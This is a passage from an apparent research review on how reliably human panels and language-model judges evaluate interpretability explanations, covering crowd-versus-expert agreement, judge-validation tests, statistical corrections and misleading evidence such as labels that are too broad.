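In an earlier evaluation, crowd workers ranked a human translation from Chinese last out of nine. But they compared each translation with another English version instead of the Chinese original, so their task differed from the professionals'. Freitag and colleagues therefore also asked new crowd workers and professionals to rate translations on the same scale, from 0 to 6.

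| Chinese to English | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| One human translation | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Another human translation | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| Highest-scoring machine | 5.11 (1st) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| Lowest-scoring machine | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) |

The professionals ranked both human translations clearly above every machine translation, but the crowd did not. The crowd gave one rating per sentence and the professionals gave three, so the crowd's ranking was noisier. But with 2,000 sentences, noise is unlikely to have hidden a gap of 0.26 points.

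The two groups' rankings were much more alike for English to German (rank correlation 0.94) than for Chinese to English (0.34). But the crowd's highest and lowest English to German averages differed by only 0.46 points, while the professionals' differed by 1.84. The crowd apparently saw the same differences but thought they were minor.

Lay judges may also have become less useful as machine translation improved. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowdsourced evaluation used older translation systems, so their findings may not apply to better ones. The same could happen with explanations, because it takes more knowledge to fault a label that is nearly right than to reject one that has nothing to do with the texts.

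A more recent comparison found almost no relationship between expert and lay ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed ratings of 1,600 news summaries that 16 automatic systems had written. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. These are the results for coherence:

| | Experts | Crowd workers |
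|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the panel's average | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Share of variance explained by which system wrote the summary | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| Correlation between the two panels' averages | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The crowd workers' ratings were consistent with each other but barely correlated with the experts' ratings (0.040). Even an unlimited number of crowd workers would have raised the correlation only to 0.044.

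The cause is unclear. The experts rated everything twice and could see each other's scores the second time, while the crowd workers rated once and alone. Matching the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles would also produce much the same results. Narayanan checked the data by recalculating agreement within each panel, which wouldn't reveal such a mix-up. This dataset is therefore weak evidence that laypeople can't judge summaries. Whatever the cause, the reliability of the two panels didn't indicate a problem.

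Expert and lay ratings can also seem to conflict when both are noisy. In Yao and colleagues' study, the skill package raised one AI model's quality score by 1.68 points among non-specialist reviewers but not at all among experts. The researchers suggest that the package made the output more readable without resolving the experts' concerns about methods. That is plausible, but the comparison involved three outputs, and neither group's ratings were reliable. The gap between experts' and beginners' scores in the Manifestation Unit study could also be due to chance.

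### Why experts disagree with each other

Experts don't always agree with each other more than laypeople do. In the summary dataset, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts in their first round. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in the second round, after they had seen each other's scores.

The first figure may be low partly because experts make more distinctions. The crowd workers' scores for the four qualities correlated with each other at 0.54 on average, compared with 0.44 for the experts. This suggests that the crowd relied more on a general impression of each summary, which would leave them fewer ways to disagree.

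*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 pathologists, who each examined 60 biopsies, with the consensus of three leading specialists. The pathologists matched the consensus on 75 percent of readings overall. The rate was 96 percent for invasive cancer but only 48 percent for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. The researchers deliberately included many cases of atypia, so the overall rate would be higher in ordinary practice.

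Before discussion, the three specialists had also disagreed on 25 percent of the 240 biopsies. Their individual diagnoses matched the eventual consensus 90.3 percent of the time, and would have matched it 99.3 percent of the time if they had only had to say whether a cancer was invasive. Much of their disagreement came from dividing a continuous range of abnormality into four categories.

Experts may disagree because the categories are finer than the evidence allows or because the question is vague, rather than because they are poor judges. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts rated conversations in which one person supported another. They agreed well on whether the supporter explored the other person's experiences, with a kappa of 0.76 (in a version that counts near misses as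 smaller disagreements), but kappa was only 0.29 for whether the supporter communicated an understanding of those experiences. Judges can read the supporter's questions in the text, but they have to infer understanding.

Experts also differ in leniency. Six professionals rated Chinese translations in detail for Freitag and colleagues, and the strictest gave nearly 80 percent more penalty points than the most lenient. Replacing a lay panel with a single expert is therefore risky.

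### Which features laypeople can judge

Whether a layperson can judge a label depends on what it takes to recognise the concept and its near misses.

| Label | What most people can check | What may need an expert |
|---|---|---|
| "Strings of capital letters" | Whether the text fits | Nothing |
| "Fantasy games" | Whether a typical text fits | Obscure games |
| "Hebrew" | Whether the letters look Hebrew | Whether the language is Hebrew or Yiddish |
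| "Albatross" | Whether the picture shows a bird | Which species it is |
| "Reactions that join carbon atoms" | Whether the text is about chemistry | What the reaction does |

Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical corrections for crowd workers' mistakes can't improve the workers' knowledge of a subject. They suggest recruiting experts for complex descriptions or specialised fields.

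A crowd can prefer a simpler but worse label. Suppose, for example, that a neuron fires only on albatrosses. Of 1,000 images, 100 show birds, including 50 seabirds, of which 10 are albatrosses. Workers recognise every bird but can't tell albatrosses from other seabirds, so each worker marks a random 30 percent of the seabirds as albatrosses. The study scores each label by how well the marks correlate with the neuron's activity.

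| Label | Who marks the images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" | Any number of workers | 0.30 |
| "Albatross" | One worker | 0.24 |
| "Albatross" | Majority of three workers | 0.20 |
| "Albatross" | Majority of nine workers | 0.13 |
| "Albatross" | Someone who knows seabirds | 1.00 |

The correct label scores lower than "bird", and adding workers lowers its score further because a majority rarely marks any particular albatross. Averaging the marks instead of taking a majority vote would help, but the correlation could never exceed 0.44, the score for the label "seabird".

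Something similar may have happened in a study of neurons in a model that identifies bird species. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed a method that explains neurons with logical combinations of concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". They used Prolific, a website for finding study participants, to recruit 100 people with proven skills in evaluating AI. The participants rated explanations from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether the concepts had the right level of detail.

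A competing method included "bird" in every explanation for this model, often as the only word. Participants rated its level of detail 3.22, almost the same as the 3.27 they gave the new method, which could name species, colours and body parts. They sometimes gave "bird" high scores even when the highlighted parts of the images were mostly heads or wings.

La Rosa and Gilpin think that inexperienced people find it hard to give "bird" a low rating when every picture contains one. They also point to the study's design, in which some participants never saw a more detailed explanation, and those rating a one-word explanation had little choice but to say that all or none of its concepts fitted. The design probably did matter, because participants could see that "bird" was too general when asked whether the concepts helped to tell bird species apart. On that question, they gave the competing method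 only 2.59 and the new one 4.30.

The researchers didn't recruit experts, even though explanations like these are meant for people who build or analyse models, because very few people both understand the logical formulas and know the model's task well. Finding them would have taken a lot of time, with little help from crowdsourcing websites, and the panel would probably have been too small for statistically significant results.

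The last reason is weaker than it sounds. The study covered 60 neurons per model, divided among three methods and three questions. If the division was even, each average score comes from only six or seven neurons, however many people rated them. Having a few outside researchers each judge all 60 would probably have lost little precision, and researchers are the people the explanations are for.

### Choosing the judges and reporting their verdicts

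Judges should come from the population the claim is about. If a paper claims that a feature represents a type of chemical reaction, the judges should be chemists. If it claims that safety staff can understand a method's explanations, the judges should be safety staff, even if chemists would be more accurate. A crowd works well for everyday concepts or claims about the public. Authors can develop and test the task, but people without a stake in the result should give the verdicts that support the paper's claims.

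A study that uses both experts and laypeople should report each group's average scores and reliability separately, as well as the correlation between the groups' averages. The average scores matter because a correlation doesn't show whether one group scores higher than the other. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd and expert ratings of summaries and reports an alpha of −0.35 between the two groups for consistency. The experts gave mostly high scores, while the crowd's scores were spread more evenly.

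Researchers shouldn't combine the groups into one coefficient, because it can make two conflicting panels look like one reliable panel. The eight people who rated the summaries form 28 pairs. On coherence, two experts correlate at 0.56, two crowd workers at 0.49, and an expert and a crowd worker at about 0.03. The average over all 28 pairs is 0.25, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to a reliability of 0.73 for the average of all eight ratings. That average mixes two almost unrelated opinions, with more weight on the crowd's because there were five crowd workers and three experts, but a reader who saw only the 0.73 would think all eight had measured the same quality fairly well.

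## Can language models take the place of some judges?

Language models already do most of the judging. Usually one model labels each feature and a second model scores the label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) reports that most SAE evaluations now rely on this procedure. People mainly check the scoring model, so a study needs enough human judges to show that the model is an adequate substitute. Those judges only have to judge a sample of the features.

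### How models score explanations

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compare several scoring methods, including three common ones:

- In detection, the model reads an explanation and some texts, then says which texts make the feature fire.
- In fuzzing, each text has some marked tokens, and the model says whether the marks fit the explanation.
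- In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations.

Detection cost about 0.6 cents per feature with an open-weight model, compared with $2.16 per explanation for crowd workers in the vision-neuron study.

Paulo and colleagues also had people grade, from 1 to 4, how well explanations described texts. The grades covered 81 features and 700 texts. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these grades, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Whether 0.69 is good depends on how well people agree with each other. If two people's grades correlated at 0.60, a perfect scorer would reach a correlation of only about 0.77 with one person's grades.

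Without that baseline, a match rate is hard to interpret. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that evaluates interpretability research, and in *The Story is Not the Science* they report that it agreed with human experts more than 80 percent of the time. But only one expert assessed each of the 30 projects, so we don't know whether a second expert would have agreed with the first more or less often than the system did.

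*RouterInterp* (2026), which explains how some language models route text between specialised subnetworks, uses agreement between people as a baseline for judging a model's labels. Two people and a model labelled each example, and the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, with no statistically significant difference. In a small study, though, a much worse model might also show no significant difference. Two newer tests avoid this problem by requiring evidence that the model is good enough.

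### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose the following steps:

1. At least three people and the model separately label 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
2. The researchers leave out one person. For each item, they compare how well that person and the model match the remaining people.
3. They calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
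4. They test whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, which reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. They repeat this for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The allowance of 0.2 is generous. Suppose a model does worse than an expert on 15 of 100 items, better on five and equally well on the rest. Its net loss is 0.10, far enough below 0.2 that the model would normally win.

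Yes-or-no verdicts also make the test less informative with only three people. When two of the three disagree about an item, any answer matches exactly one of them, so the model and the third person always tie on that item.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. These models are now old, but the study still shows how much the result depends on the question. On images of skin lesions, for instance, the models passed on colour but did poorly on shape.

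### Swapping one label in a panel

The first test requires the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement by working with panels of labels instead of individual people. Each item needs at least three human labels, which can come from different people each time:

1. Draw a random set of items from the data, with replacement, until it is as large as the original set.
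2. Draw three human labels for each item and calculate Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one label on each panel with the model's label and calculate alpha again.
4. Subtract the first alpha from the second and add a margin of 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).
5. Repeat this a few hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95 percent of the repetitions.

If the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so alpha with the model must reliably stay above 0.56. The margin shrinks for panels larger than three because replacing one label has less effect.

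Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated labels, where they knew the right answers. With 100 items, 88 percent of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed, and with 200 items, 98 percent did. Fewer than 5 percent of the less accurate models passed. In real data, models that passed with 300 items typically needed just over 100 to pass. Yes-or-no labels require more items than labels with several categories, so 100 may be too few for many feature studies.

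The researchers then tested 18 models on 20 datasets, with each model judging only the kinds of data it could process. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35 percent), or 95 (47 percent) when each pair used its best prompting method. The second figure is biased upward because each extra prompting method gives a model another chance to pass by luck. A team should choose its prompt on one set of items and run the test on another.

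The results depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none did with datasets about persuasion and loneliness. None of the datasets involved explanations of features, so an interpretability team can't assume that its scorer would pass.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where the human alpha is at least 0.2. When alpha is much lower, even a model that labels at random can pass. A panel of three judges gives three pairs of labels, and replacing one judge with random labels removes any agreement beyond chance from two of those pairs, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. An alpha of 0.30 would fall by 0.20, far more than the margin of 0.07, but an alpha of 0.05 would fall by only about 0.03, well within the margin of 0.095. The judges in the Manifestation Unit study had alphas close to zero, so a model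 that picked its scores at random could probably have passed as a replacement for one of them.

Few of the feature studies described so far could have run either test, because most collected only one or two verdicts per item. The medical search study had five judges but only 30 passages. A proper test with three people and 100 items takes 300 human verdicts, however many features the model scores afterward.

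### A match rate of 97 percent and a correlation of 0.74

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score explanations and checked it against three human annotators. For each of 30 features, the annotators each read texts that activated the feature, wrote an explanation, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it, making 450 predictions per person.

| | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator | Average |
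|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that matched the model's | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Correlation with the model's scores | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The match rate compares individual answers, and the correlation compares scores for whole features. A feature's score is the share of the 15 predictions that were correct.

Most of the answers were probably "no", which raises the match rate. In one set of 15 texts printed in the paper, for a feature that fires on words for round shapes, only five or six mention anything round. The others are about subjects such as stock trading and American football, and both a person and a model will easily reject them. If every feature had ten texts this easy, all of the about 12 mismatches would be among the other 150 texts, where the match rate would be 92 percent.

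Easy texts don't affect the correlation because they add the same ten correct answers to every feature's score. Only the harder texts make one feature score higher than another. Average scores for the two SAE methods in this check were about 0.92, or nearly 14 correct answers out of 15, so the scores varied little. If the model gets 14 right on a feature and a person gets 15, they match on 93 percent of the texts, but a difference of one text is large when most features score between 13 and 15.

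With 30 features, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.87, so the differences between the three annotators could be due to chance.

Jin and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini is a suitable proxy for human evaluation. Their figures support using it for averages over many features, but much less for deciding which individual features have good explanations. Because the annotators wrote their own explanations, the study can't show whether people would understand the model's. It compared each annotator with the model but not with the other annotators, although all three seem to have judged the same features. Comparing the annotators with each other would have shown whether 97 percent is high for this task.

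The researchers could use the same data for the panel-swapping test, but they would have to resample whole features instead of individual texts. A feature that is hard to understand can cause mistakes on several of its 15 texts, so the study has closer to 30 independent items than 450.

Individual features' scores also change a lot when new activating texts are drawn, and extra human judges can't fix that. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the texts for the same features, the intraclass correlation for detection scores was only 0.18 on one language model and 0.07 on another, so at least 80 percent of the variation in scores was noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a team would have to average about 19 draws to raise a reliability of 0.18 to 0.80. Scores averaged over many features were much more stable.

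### Correcting the model with a few human verdicts

A model can be useful even if it judges less accurately than a person. If people judge a random sample of the features, researchers can estimate the model's average error and subtract it. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023.

Suppose a model accepts the explanations of 84 percent of 5,000 features. People then judge another 200 features, drawn at random from the same SAE. They accept 77 percent of these, while the model accepts 86 percent. The model is nine points too generous, so the corrected estimate is

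84 − (86 − 77) = 75 percent

The method gains precision when the model and the people usually agree. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance of the estimate, which one can write as

p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here p is the model's acceptance rate on the n features that only the model judged, and m is the number of features that people judged. The model and the people disagree on a share d of those m features, and their acceptance rates on them differ by b.

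If the model and the human judges disagree on 15 percent of the 200 features, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the human verdicts alone. The 5,000 model verdicts therefore add only about as much precision as 40 more human verdicts would. If they disagreed on just 5 percent and the model's verdicts were three points too favorable, the standard error would fall to 1.7 points, as if people had judged more than 600 features.

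A poor model can make the estimate less precise. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between chatbot answers only 68 percent of the time. A model that disagreed with people on 32 percent of features would raise the standard error in the example to about 4.0 points. A later version of the method, PPI++, gives the model's verdicts less weight when they do little to improve the estimate.

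The correction is unbiased only if the features people check are representative of all the features the estimate covers, and the simplest way to ensure this is to choose them at random. Suppose people checked only the features with the highest automatic scores and always agreed with the model. The correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 84 percent, even if the model had rated the rest too highly. Dropping features that the human judges disagree on would cause a similar problem, because the model may make most of its mistakes on those.

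A team can include more of the difficult features if it records each feature's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Choosing features based on earlier verdicts is harder to handle. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that most versions of the method assume that selection does not depend on earlier verdicts, although some newer ones allow it to.

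The correction also treats the human verdicts as the truth, so it removes the model's average bias but not the judges' bias. The vision-neuron study instead used a model's estimates as a prior, which let the model's errors into the result. With the correction, model verdicts can make up for having few human-judged features, but not for having few human judges. If judges' acceptance rates have a standard deviation of five points, relying on a single judge raises the standard error in the example from 2.7 to about 5.7 points. With three judges who each rate all 200 features, it would be about 4 points.

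### When the explainer and the scorer share mistakes

When one model writes explanations and another scores them, both may misinterpret a feature in the same way. If the explainer labels a feature "Hebrew" because it missed the Yiddish texts, for example, a scorer that rates the label against the same texts may miss them too. A high score may therefore not be the independent confirmation that researchers often take it for.

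Models share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Choosing a scorer from another company is therefore sensible but not enough. Jin and colleagues rescored their features with GPT-5, and its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, but this is little evidence about mistakes that both OpenAI models make.

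Two models can't earn a good score just by agreeing with each other, because detection, fuzzing and simulation compare predictions with the network's real activations. If a feature labeled "Hebrew" also activates on Yiddish, and the test texts include Yiddish, a scorer that relies on the label will predict no activation on those texts and its score will fall.

But the choice of texts matters, because a scorer might find the right answers without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features. Texts on which a feature didn't fire had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 for texts on which it did. A rule that only counted the marks, given the number in the non-firing texts, was right 96.9 percent of the time, averaged over the two kinds of text, compared with 83.8 percent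 for the language models that read the explanations.

The models showed little sign of exploiting this clue. Neither of the two models that Chen tested for it followed the number of marks, and one scored about the same after Chen removed the clues. The possibility of such a clue is still a good reason to include a control in which the scorer gets another feature's explanation. The explanation must have mattered in Chen's own simulation test, where a commercial model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the right explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one.

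Another option is to remove the explainer. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), the judge sees several texts and picks the one on which the feature doesn't fire. Judges who do this well have evidently found a pattern, so nobody needs to describe it. Across 40 features, two people's accuracy correlated at 0.87, and Claude Sonnet's correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. This tests whether a feature is interpretable, but a team that wants to publish a label still has to check the label.

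A larger comparison in the same study tested five models and a human judge on 56 features. The four strongest models correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.91, but with the human at only 0.77 to 0.84. Errors shared by the models could explain this gap, but so could noise in the human's scores, because the person answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature and the models answered 100.

Human judges can expose errors that models share if people don't make the same errors. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect mistakes that a model shares with the human annotators. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a judge who always gives the human majority's answer gets the best possible score on their measure. A model that shared people's preference for simple labels could therefore pass such tests easily.

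For explanations, it is safer to compare both people's and the model's predictions with the actual activations. Three people and the model could read the same model-written explanations and predict whether features fire on 100 new texts, with each text testing a different feature. If the model predicts much better than the people, the explanations may rely on knowledge or associations that other models have but human readers lack. If the people and the model make the same wrong predictions, the problem is probably in the explanations.

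## What can agreement among judges not show?

In most studies of feature labels, every judge reads the same few texts. If those texts are misleading, the whole panel can agree on the wrong verdict, and adding judges who read the same texts won't help.

### When every judge sees the same evidence

According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a large enough panel of reasonably good judges is almost certain to be right. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) argue that the theorem doesn't apply to most real juries, because jurors all hear the same evidence and it is sometimes misleading. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, adding jurors wouldn't help, because they would hear the same misleading evidence.

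In their model, jurors interpret the evidence independently, but the evidence itself may mislead even an ideal observer. If π is the probability that it points to the truth, and M is the probability that the majority interprets it as an ideal observer would, then

probability that the majority is right = πM + (1 − π)(1 − M)

As the panel grows, M approaches 1 and the panel's accuracy approaches π.

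Suppose the texts in a study point to the right verdict for 90 percent of features, and each judge interprets them correctly 87 percent of the time. A majority of three judges is right 86 percent of the time and a majority of five 89 percent, but no panel can do better than 90 percent. If half of the labels are right, and the texts are equally likely to mislead judges about right and wrong labels, then even a label that a thousand judges unanimously accept is at most 90 percent likely to be right. Adding a judge from another lab wouldn't help unless that judge saw different texts.

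Unanimity can even be a sign of bias. *Too good to be true* (2016) considers witnesses who pick a suspect out of a line-up. If just one line-up in ten thousand is biased towards the suspect, agreement among ten witnesses is weaker evidence of guilt than agreement among three. Witnesses make mistakes, so ten of them should rarely all agree. When they do, a biased line-up becomes a likely explanation.

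The same can happen with labels. Suppose half the labels are right, judges err 13 percent of the time, and for one label in a hundred, a flaw in the study leads every judge to say yes. After one yes, the label is 86 percent likely to be right. That probability peaks at 98 percent after four unanimous yes votes, then falls to 88 percent after twenty. But if judges hardly ever make mistakes, unanimity is normal and no reason for suspicion.

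### Labels that are too broad

Texts that strongly activate a feature are predictably misleading, because a label that is too broad fits them as well as the correct one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on pets, with a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall: share of firing pictures that fit the label | Precision: share of fitting pictures on which the neuron fires | Pictures that do both, as a share of those that do either |
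|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "Pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Judges who see only the pictures on which the neuron fires are measuring recall, so they can't tell "pet" from "animal". Measuring precision instead wouldn't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Intersection over union, shown in the last column, identifies the right label.

The researchers then tested 18 such measures on neurons with known or well-fitting concepts. In one test they deleted half of the marks showing which inputs contained the concept, as if the label were too narrow. In the other they doubled the number of marks by adding them to random inputs, as if the label were too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Recall fell for 99 percent of neurons in the first test but for none in the second. Only five measures passed both tests, including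 correlation and intersection over union. Passing doesn't prove that a measure is reliable, but failing is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

Adding random inputs to the strongest ones isn't enough to reliably catch labels that are too broad. When half of the sample came from the top activations and half was random, correlation detected such labels only 60 percent of the time, compared with almost 100 percent on the full data. This is because most features are rare. Suppose a feature fires on one text in a thousand and its label fits two in a thousand. If judges see 15 random texts on which the feature doesn't fire, the chance that any of them fits the label, and so reveals the mistake, is only about 1.5 percent.

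Judges who see only a feature's strongest activations also can't tell when a label is too narrow because it leaves out things that activate the feature more weakly. Oikarinen and colleagues included two methods that use large language models to write detailed descriptions in the first version of their crowd study of vision neurons. Both methods' descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the neurons' activations, no better than simpler methods and well below the best method's 0.19. The researchers suspect that the two methods focus on the strongest activations and so produce descriptions too specific for the weaker ones.

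### Patterns that change with the dataset

A label can fit every strong activation in one dataset and fail completely in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out small objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

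To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in each of many sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron. Others contained the sentences that most activated a random direction in the network's activations, which has no special role in the model, or sentences chosen at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were random.

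| How the sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators agreed on a pattern for 92 percent of the neurons, but they found patterns just as often for random directions. Most of these patterns were real, since the annotators rarely agreed on one in random sentences. BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, so the sentences that lie furthest in almost any direction tend to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the common theme changes from one dataset to the next. Across four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

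With so few sets, neurons could be up to about 20 percentage points more likely than random directions to show a pattern. The study also covered mainly the last layer of a model that is now old, and SAE features may be less prone to the illusion than neurons. A team can check for the illusion with little extra work by drawing texts from several datasets and including some random directions among the features. If judges find patterns in the random directions as often as in the features, the team can learn little about the features from the judges' agreement.

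### Similar texts that don't activate the feature

A feature can also fail to activate on texts that look just like its top examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the share of such texts that activate it. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They used no labels, so a bad label couldn't have caused a low score.

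They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Of 1,347 features with high automatic interpretability scores, 82 (6 percent) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Some of the 82 may have fired so rarely by chance, because ten texts give only a rough estimate. A feature that fires on 80 percent of similar texts will fire on five or fewer out of ten about 3 percent of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain the 23. The share of insensitive features in the whole SAE could be higher or lower, since the study excluded rare features and those that needed a long context to fire.

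The researchers also checked whether the new texts were similar. Annotators saw several texts that activated a feature, plus one more text, without knowing where the extra one came from.

| Extra text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the language model, did not activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
| Real text that activated the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
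| Written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

At least one of the researchers was among the annotators, but the blinding and the third group make it unlikely that the annotators approved everything. They could recognise unrelated texts but could hardly tell texts that activated the feature from those that didn't. Even complete agreement about the examples would therefore not have revealed the low sensitivity, which could only be found by running the new texts through the network.

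Missed cases matter most when people want to use a feature as a detector. Tian and colleagues mention a feature for harmful requests. Every text that activates it may be a harmful request, but the feature could still fail to activate on many others. They also found that features in larger SAEs were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million.

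### Plausible or faithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgment has no place in deciding whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. People can't judge this, they argue, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. On their view, people's approval of an explanation measures its plausibility, which is how convincing they find it.

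A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do harm, for example when a judge in court sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the more practical test of whether an explanation helps people do their work. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations more and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

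These arguments are convincing for ratings, but not for every use of human judges. In the crowd study of vision neurons, people only marked which images fitted a label, and the neurons' activations then showed whether the label was correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar method, forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's decision. They note that using predictions to test faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This assumption hardly matters for a label such as "pet", which is only meant to describe when the neuron fires. It matters much more for an explanation of why a model refused a request, because different internal processes could lead to the same refusal. For that kind of explanation, changing the network's activations and observing the result provides better evidence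 and doesn't require a panel of judges.

No single test has settled whether explanations are faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that existing tests rely on different assumptions and can give different results for the same kind of explanation.

### Checking judges against the network

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, treat agreement between people as only a small part of evaluation. They propose five things to evaluate: whether a method identifies the right parts of the network, how much of the behaviour those parts explain, how stable the findings are, whether the parts cause the behaviour, and whether people can understand and use the explanation. For the last of these, they suggest four tasks:

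- predict the model's behaviour on new inputs
- identify the cause of an error
- propose a fix for an error
- write or interpret explanations independently, to measure agreement

In the prediction task, some predictions are made with the explanation and some without it, and the explanation's usefulness is

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Comparing judges' scores with and without the explanation matters because people can predict a lot without help. If a feature fires on one text in ten, someone who always predicts that it won't fire will be right 90 percent of the time. A panel that scores 92 percent with the explanation has gained very little from it.

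For feature labels, a label from another feature is a better comparison than no label, because judges in both groups then do the same task. Half of the judges could get the right label for the first feature and a wrong one for the second, and the other half could get the reverse. No judge would see the same texts twice, and differences in how careful the judges are would mostly cancel out.

Labels from other features are often easy to reject, so rejecting them shows little more than that the judges are paying attention. Researchers should also include labels deliberately made too broad, such as "animal" instead of "pet". If judges accept these as often as the originals, the design can't detect when a label is too broad.

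Running the same evaluation on a randomised network tests whether good scores depend on anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. A language model then labelled the features and tested the labels. In many cases, especially with larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones.

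The features in Heap and colleagues' random copies tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, as in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled network, so their labels can be accurate without being evidence that the network learned a concept. Heap and colleagues used no human judges, and people may more easily notice how these features differ from a trained network's, as Bricken and colleagues' single judge seemed to.

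| Design | What the verdicts are compared with | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
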